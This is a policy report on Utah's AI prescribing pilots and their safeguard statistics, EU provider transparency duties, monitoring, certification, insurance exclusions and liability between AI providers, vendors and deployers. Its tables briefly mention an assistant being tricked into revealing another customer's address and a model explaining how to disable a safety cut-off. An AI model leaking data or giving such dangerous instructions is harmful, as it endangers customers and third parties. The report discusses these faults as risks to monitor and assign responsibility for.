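Utah's first agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool for diagnosing dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. In a later pilot with the company Doctronic, AI renews existing prescriptions. The state added three more health pilots to the programme in October 2026 (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

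### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health began its one-year pilot on 5 October 2026. Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer health questions and upload photographs of their face. The AI analyses the photographs and recommends a treatment, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. It can prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin. It must block, or refer to a physician, anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

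It is unclear whether Nolla relies on another company's foundation model. Its investor General Catalyst refers to "proprietary models", which could mean models that Nolla trained from scratch or adapted from another company's. Patients in the pilot have no easy way to find out.

Physicians check less as Utah's pilot goes on, similar to how GDS released GOV.UK Chat in stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the checks, and KSL reports the company's patient numbers.

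| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| 2 | About 500 more, or 400 if the 500 include the first group | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A monthly audit of at least 10%, plus any reported harm or clinical disagreement |

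### What the first 500 patients could reveal

If 1% of the AI's prescriptions are wrong and each patient gets one prescription, the chance of at least one wrong prescription is 63% among the first 100 patients (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 98% among the next 400.

Physicians also have to notice the error, and the experiment with AI-drafted replies to patients showed that they often do not. The bottom row of the table assumes that each physician misses half the errors, that the two physicians in stage 1 miss them independently, and that one physician reviews each prescription in stage 2.

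| | Stage 1: 100 patients | Stage 2: 400 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prescriptions expected | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 98% |
| Chance that a physician notices at least one | 53% | 87% |

The two stages together would probably reveal a 1% error rate, but that would not stop the pilot. To leave stage 1, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time. A system that chose the wrong prescription in 1% of cases and otherwise agreed with physicians would reach 99% and pass. If Nolla later treated 10,000 people at that error rate, about 100 would get the wrong prescription.

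A sample of 100 also makes the 95% test unreliable. According to *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors*, a news summary reposted by Responsibility2nd (2026), Nolla has reported agreement above 96%. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would fail about one time in five, while one with a true rate of 90% would pass about 6% of the time. The state requires good results "across hundreds of cases", according to its FAQ, so the office may want more evidence than 100 prescriptions.

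Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety, since two acne creams may both be reasonable choices. The state asks companies to compare the AI's disagreements with how often physicians disagree among themselves. It also requires that the system miss no "hard stops", the cases it must block or hand over. This is the right priority because giving a pregnant patient an unsuitable drug is worse than choosing the second-best cream. But if only five of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop, a system that misses one in five would still have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of catching them all. Testing the system with made-up patients who should trigger hard stops would give much better evidence. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, but the number of hard stops among them matters more than the total.

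In stage 3, a 10% audit of 1,000 prescriptions a month would cover 100. If ten of the 1,000 were wrong, the audit would have about a 35% chance of missing all of them. By then the state relies mostly on patients to report problems, and a patient whose acne does not improve may cancel the subscription without reporting it.

### Who checks the results and what ends the pilot

Nolla reports every month to the AI office, which supervises the pilot with Utah's Division of Professional Licensing. The reports cover complaints, cases passed to a physician and how often the AI and physicians agreed. Independent auditors and academic health organisations also review the AI's decisions, with patients' identities removed. This outside check matters because Nolla has a financial interest in reaching the next stage.

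The AI's independent prescribing pauses after a severe harm, data breach or critical system failure. Nolla must report the incident within 24 hours and return to having physicians review every prescription. The office can also end the agreement at any time for any reason. Otherwise it expires after 12 months, though the office can extend it twice, by up to a year each time.

Nolla remains liable for harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim responsibility for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Each prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, and Nolla must either have insurance that covers the AI's mistakes or be able to pay for them itself.

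### The doctors' objections

The sharpest dispute so far has been over Doctronic. Its software was due to renew prescriptions for almost 200 drugs, including antidepressants and anticlotting agents, according to *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026). An error with some of these drugs could do serious harm.

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They objected that AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight, and warned against letting financial motives override the duty to protect patients. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every refill, that medical experts had reviewed the plan, and that the state had no financial interest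 in the outcome. It added that the board should have made its recommendation in a public meeting.

The reply was a good reason not to stop the pilot that day, but it was less convincing about the later phases, in which patients would receive refills before any physician had seen them. For those phases, the state relied on benchmarks, random checks and its power to cancel.

The state has since improved one of these benchmarks. Doctronic originally needed 250 refills in total before its AI could work with less supervision, but it now needs 250 for each group of medications. Under the old rule, a group that made up a tenth of the refills might have had only 25. If 1% of that group's refills were wrong, the chance of seeing at least one error would have been 22% with 25 refills, compared with 92% with 250. The office also removed two drugs from the list, and the board now has a working group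 that comments on new proposals, including Nolla's.

John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, objects to the acne pilot on the broader ground that such tools should not practise medicine autonomously, according to the summary that Responsibility2nd reposted. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told KSL that Utah has a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. Margaret Busse, the head of the commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped the refill pilot would show where AI can safely reduce costs in low-risk care. A year of results could show whether the AI makes more mistakes than physicians, but not whether a physician should see every patient as a matter of principle.

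### Which small organisations each approach helps

Colorado's exemption would have applied automatically to every small firm that met the conditions, without the state examining its tool. Utah examines each product closely, so it can supervise only a few at a time. Utah's office has named five companies with prescribing or treatment pilots, in addition to its two earlier agreements.

Utah's process also suits a startup with investors better than a small clinic. A hundred subscribers bring Nolla $499 a month, which would pay for very little of the physicians' time in stage 1, but the company could draw on the $4.5 million it had raised, according to Nolla Health (2025). A clinic with ten employees would struggle to write a 50-page proposal and then report every month.

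Neither state's approach would help the heat-pump firm much, because its warranty assistant makes no consequential decisions as Colorado defines them and no Utah licensing rule blocks its use.

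## Proposals for sharing safety work among model providers, vendors and deployers

Colorado dropped some of its deployers' duties, and Utah supervises a few companies closely. Another approach is to keep the safety work but give it to an organisation that can do it once for many deployers, such as the model provider, a public laboratory or an insurer.

### What model providers tell the companies that build on them

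The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) sets out what a provider should tell "downstream providers", the companies that build its model into their own AI systems. The code is voluntary, but following it helps a provider show that it complies with the AI Act. A provider that signs must document its model, keep the documentation up to date, and publish a contact address for requests. If a downstream provider needs more information to understand the model's limits or to meet its own legal duties, the signatory must supply it within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

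The heat-pump firm cannot make such a request because it has built nothing, but its vendor can. The vendor might ask how reliably the model reads tables of warranty periods, and the firm could then ask the vendor for the answer. An organisation that builds its own application through an API would usually count as a downstream provider and could ask directly. Signatories also keep the documentation of older versions for ten years after the model's release. That could help a recruitment vendor if an applicant challenges a ranking made by a model that has since been retired.

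The provider does most of the work, but the total time spent can be much lower. If 500 vendors each spent 20 hours testing how well a model reads tables, they would spend 10,000 hours in total. The provider could instead run the test once and send them all the results.

The main objection is that providers can still withhold what they consider a trade secret, so a vendor may get an answer as vague as some of those on the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet. The documentation commitments also exclude many models released under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose a systemic risk. Some large companies had not signed the code as of January 2026, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The AI Act still binds them, but the 14-day deadline does not, because it comes from the code. The EU's AI Office can enforce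 the Act's rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

### System cards and usage policies

Many providers also publish a system card, a report on a model's tests and known weaknesses. *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* asks providers for reports of this kind, covering a model's intended uses, limitations and risks, how they tested it, and what those tests left out. The guidance is voluntary and comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups.

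A deployer can turn a weakness listed in a model card into test questions. If the card reports worse results in languages other than English, a heat-pump firm with Polish-speaking customers could ask the model ten warranty questions in Polish. This takes about an hour and is a better use of the card than comparing benchmark scores.

Usage policies prohibit some uses of a model and can attach conditions to others, such as review by a qualified professional before anyone acts on legal or medical advice. A firm should read the policy before it chooses a use, because it could lose access to the model if it breaches it. But a policy leaves most of the safety work with the firm, because the model may not refuse a prohibited use. For example, a general-purpose chatbot may rank job applicants for a recruiter even if its terms prohibit this.

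### Notice of incidents

If a provider finds that a new version of its model misreads tables, its customers need to know quickly. The Partnership on AI's guidance recommends that providers notify partners of significant incidents, though it lists this as going beyond the minimum for specialised models released openly.

Providers rarely share what their monitoring finds. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya found that companies offering models through an API monitor for policy violations, but they found little evidence that anyone published summaries of the results. Providers worry about trade secrets and legal trouble if they disclose a problem. Companies that build applications hold the records of actual use, but privacy rules and contracts may prevent them from sharing these.

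Pratt and Tanjaya suggest that deployers may be best placed to collect information on use, and providers to combine it. One heat-pump firm might see two wrong answers about tables and dismiss them, while a provider that received the same complaint from 300 companies would know that the fault was in the model. Each report would take the firm a few minutes if the vendor offered a button for submitting it.

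The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on incident response, but its plans have little for small deployers so far. Slides from its May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as an exchange among frontier developers, researchers, governments and civil society. More than 400 people took part in the workshop. In November the institute named clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). (SI is the new federal term for AI.)

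A public agency can adapt the City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template with blanks for the agency's name. It has five phases: preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and a review afterwards. For a heat-pump firm, containment could mean stopping its AI system from answering warranty questions, and preparation would include finding out how to do that at a weekend.

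### Testing once for many deployers

Governments and researchers can also test models on behalf of everyone who uses them. The Open Data Institute, for example, has published a test set of questions about British government services. In July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Taxpayers or research funders pay for such tests, and a small firm can read the results for free.

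*Under the radar?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, explains why these results are of limited use to a deployer. The institute interviewed 16 experts from model providers, testing companies, universities and civil society, and concluded that testing a model is not enough to establish whether a product built on it is safe. The product's users, its interface and the tools it can access all affect what happens, and even a small change to the application can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably. New York therefore could not have learned from a high NIST score whether its chatbot would find the right page on tips.

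Developers can also train a model on the test questions, which the institute compares to seeing an exam paper in advance. It suggests keeping some questions secret. NIST's scores should be harder to inflate if developers cannot see its exclusive data. But a city cannot check whether secret questions resemble the ones its residents ask, so it would still need a few test questions of its own.

National AI institutes can also test whole products. Britain's AI Security Institute took part in red-teaming GOV.UK Chat, but it could not realistically do the same for every small deployment, such as a local council's parking assistant.

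Regulatory sandboxes have a similar limit, because a regulator such as Utah's AI office can supervise only a few products at a time. Sandboxes help small deployers most when a vendor enters one and shares the findings. A single trial of a CV-ranking tool could then inform 200 recruitment firms, and none of them would have to write the 50-page proposal that Utah requires.

Groups of cities could share test questions, as the GovAI Coalition's members could do alongside the forms and contract terms they already share. Suppose 40 cities each want a test set of 200 questions about building permits, and 150 of these concern state rules that apply in all of them. If writing a question and its ideal answer takes 15 minutes, a city working alone would need 50 hours. If the cities divided the 150 common questions among themselves, each would need about 13.5 hours, including 12.5 hours for its 50 questions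 on local rules.

Sharing test scores is risky because a tool could pass in one city and fail in another if the cities gave it different documents to search. This could happen with Everett and Bellevue, which have both used Govstream's tools. A failure is more useful to share than a pass. If Everett caught a tool giving wrong advice about garages, Bellevue could try the same question in two minutes.

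### NIST on monitoring deployed systems

Tests before launch miss some faults, so someone has to monitor the system after launch. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three 2025 NIST workshops and a review of 87 papers, and divides monitoring into six categories. The table applies these categories to the heat-pump firm's assistant. The suggestions in the last column do not come from NIST.

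| Category | Question for the firm's assistant | Who could most easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still answer warranty questions correctly? | The vendor reruns the questions, and the firm judges the answers |
| Operations | Is it available, and how long do customers wait? | The vendor |
| Human factors | Do customers understand the answers and know how to reach a person? | The firm |
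| Security | Can someone trick it into revealing another customer's address? | The vendor, with help from the model provider |
| Compliance | Does it disclose that it is AI? | The vendor, though the firm can see for itself |
| Large-scale impacts | Do thousands of similar assistants mislead people in the same way? | The model provider, researchers and governments |

NIST's publication lists problems but does not give firms instructions. Workshop participants complained that there were no trusted standards for monitoring and that it was often unclear what to measure. They also cited cost and the difficulty of hiring experts. The publication's open questions include who is responsible for monitoring and how to reduce the burden on the customer.

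One participant said that companies have no incentive to build monitoring unless customers will pay for it. This makes it hard to rely on the market, because a small firm comparing two assistants can see their prices but not how carefully each vendor reads its logs. Cities could require monitoring in their tenders, as Everett did in its contract. A ten-person firm on a standard subscription lacks that leverage and mostly depends on larger customers to demand monitoring.

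Participants also warned that customers tend to answer pop-up surveys only when they are unhappy. The heat-pump firm would learn more if its receptionist noted every caller who mentioned something the assistant had told them.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate could let a deployer rely on an independent auditor instead of doing some checks itself. But a certificate like the startup's ISO 42001 covers an organisation's policies and procedures, so a vendor could hold one and still sell an assistant that gets one warranty question in ten wrong. The first European standard for the AI Act will not solve this problem either, because it covers quality management.

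A small buyer would benefit more from a product certificate that states the tasks, languages and model version the auditor tested. The vendor would pay for the audit and spread the cost over its customers. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants governments to support independent evaluators through certification schemes and better access to models and data.

The main objection to certifying products is that a certificate would go out of date quickly. Model providers can retire a model at a few months' notice, and a vendor that switched models would have to get a new audit or rely on results for a system it no longer sold. An auditor could reduce the cost by rerunning a fixed test after each change and repeating the full audit once a year. The certificate still could not cover a price list that a deployer, such as a heat-pump firm, uploads itself.

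### What insurance covers in 2026

Insurance moves the cost of a failure instead of the work, though an insurer can also demand precautions. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they could cover a loss that it caused in the same way as any other. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes how American insurers are ending this "silent AI" cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. (It shares the abbreviation ISO with the standards body but is unrelated to it.)

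| Form | What it removes from a general liability policy |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | Advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Claims about finished work, which contractors rely on after a job ends |

The words "arising out of" make the exclusions broad. Suppose an American heat-pump firm uses a chatbot for one calculation when it designs an installation, and does everything else by hand. If that calculation contributes to a pipe leak that ruins the customer's ceiling a year later, the insurer could refuse the claim.

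The exclusions have spread quickly. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of them up to 31 July 2026, with 2,369 in force. There had been none a year earlier. About 97% of the records were for types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly hold. But the records are filings with state regulators, and one insurer can file the same form in dozens of states, so the count does not show how many firms have lost cover.

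A general liability policy would probably not have paid for a mistake like Air Canada's in any case, because a promised refund involves no injury or property damage. The firm would need professional liability cover, also known as errors and omissions, but it is also uncertain whether that would pay. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' wording does not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims.

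Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because a fault in a shared model could lead many firms to claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the claims are unrelated, it can expect about ten a year and will almost never see more than 25. If all the firms use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the average is still ten, but there would be 1,000 claims in one year out of 100 and none in the others. The insurer would have to hold far more money in reserve. It also has few past losses from which to estimate the 1%, and incident databases cannot supply that figure.

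Small firms may struggle to buy replacement cover. In August 2026 no admitted product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, filled the gap left by the new exclusions. Policies written specifically for AI exist, but most companies have not bought one, according to Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). Kenneally has an interest in the market's growth because her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks. A similar gap in cover for hacking eventually led to a large cyber insurance market, and the same may happen with AI.

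For now, a firm can ask its broker in writing whether its policy includes any of the three forms, and whether another insurer would leave them out. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that most brokers' clients have not checked. A deployer should ask its vendor the same question, since an indemnity like Everett's may be worth little if the vendor's insurance excludes AI.

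### Who should carry the duty

All these proposals require deciding how to divide responsibility. One option is to place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Legal scholars call this party the "least-cost avoider", an idea associated with Guido Calabresi. The competing option is to place the duty on whoever chose to use AI for the task, as the tribunal did with Air Canada.

A simple calculation supports the first view. American courts sometimes judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), and expect people to take the precaution if B < P × L. Suppose a vendor with 200 customers is about to switch models, and the switch has a 10% chance of introducing a fault that would cost each customer $500.

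- **One firm tests for itself:** Grading 100 answers takes about eight hours, or $500 at $60 an hour. This would save the firm an expected $50 (10% of $500), so it is not worth doing.
- **The vendor tests for everyone:** Running a larger test costs, say, $1,000. It would save the customers an expected $10,000 in total (10% of $500 × 200), so it is well worth doing.

If customers alone are responsible for testing, each can sensibly decide not to test, and nobody catches a fault that would have been easy to find.

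But the heat-pump firm could also keep warranty questions away from the assistant, which is cheaper than testing, and only the firm knows how much it would lose by doing so. Supporters of placing the duty on the deployer can add that a model provider cannot foresee every use of its model, and that a customer with a complaint knows the firm's name but may never have heard of the vendor.

The Partnership on AI divides the work in roughly this way. It asks model providers to evaluate the model, build in safeguards, document its limits and offer a channel for feedback, and it leaves the risks of a specific use to the companies that develop applications. This division doesn't settle what a firm is responsible for when it buys a finished application and only changes the settings. The table compares how the two principles apply to four faults.

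| Fault | Who can prevent it most cheaply | Who chose the use |
|---|---|---|
| The warranty sheet is out of date | The firm | The firm |
| A new model misreads the warranty table | The vendor, by testing before the switch | The firm |
| The model explains how to disable a safety cut-off | The model provider, with the vendor's guardrails as a second check | The firm |
| A manager asks the assistant which technician to hire | The firm | The firm |

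The principles conflict only in the two middle rows, where a firm given the duty would have to find faults in systems it cannot inspect. To meet that duty, it would have to test after every update, buy insurance that may not be available, or stop using the system for that purpose.

The least-cost principle works only when people agree on the cause of a problem. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison with a blended soup, in which nobody can pick out the ingredient that tastes wrong, and sometimes only the combination is at fault. Pratt and Tanjaya found that organisations tend to blame one another when they have not agreed on responsibilities. A customer with a $500 repair bill should not have to wait while three companies argue about whether a search index was at fault.

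The two principles can be combined by having the firm pay the customer, then recover the money from the vendor if the vendor failed in one of its duties. This works only if each party's duties are settled in advance, because an expert's report on the cause would cost more than the repair. A contract or a law could require the vendor to test before each change of model and keep the results. The firm would then need to prove only that the vendor had skipped the test.
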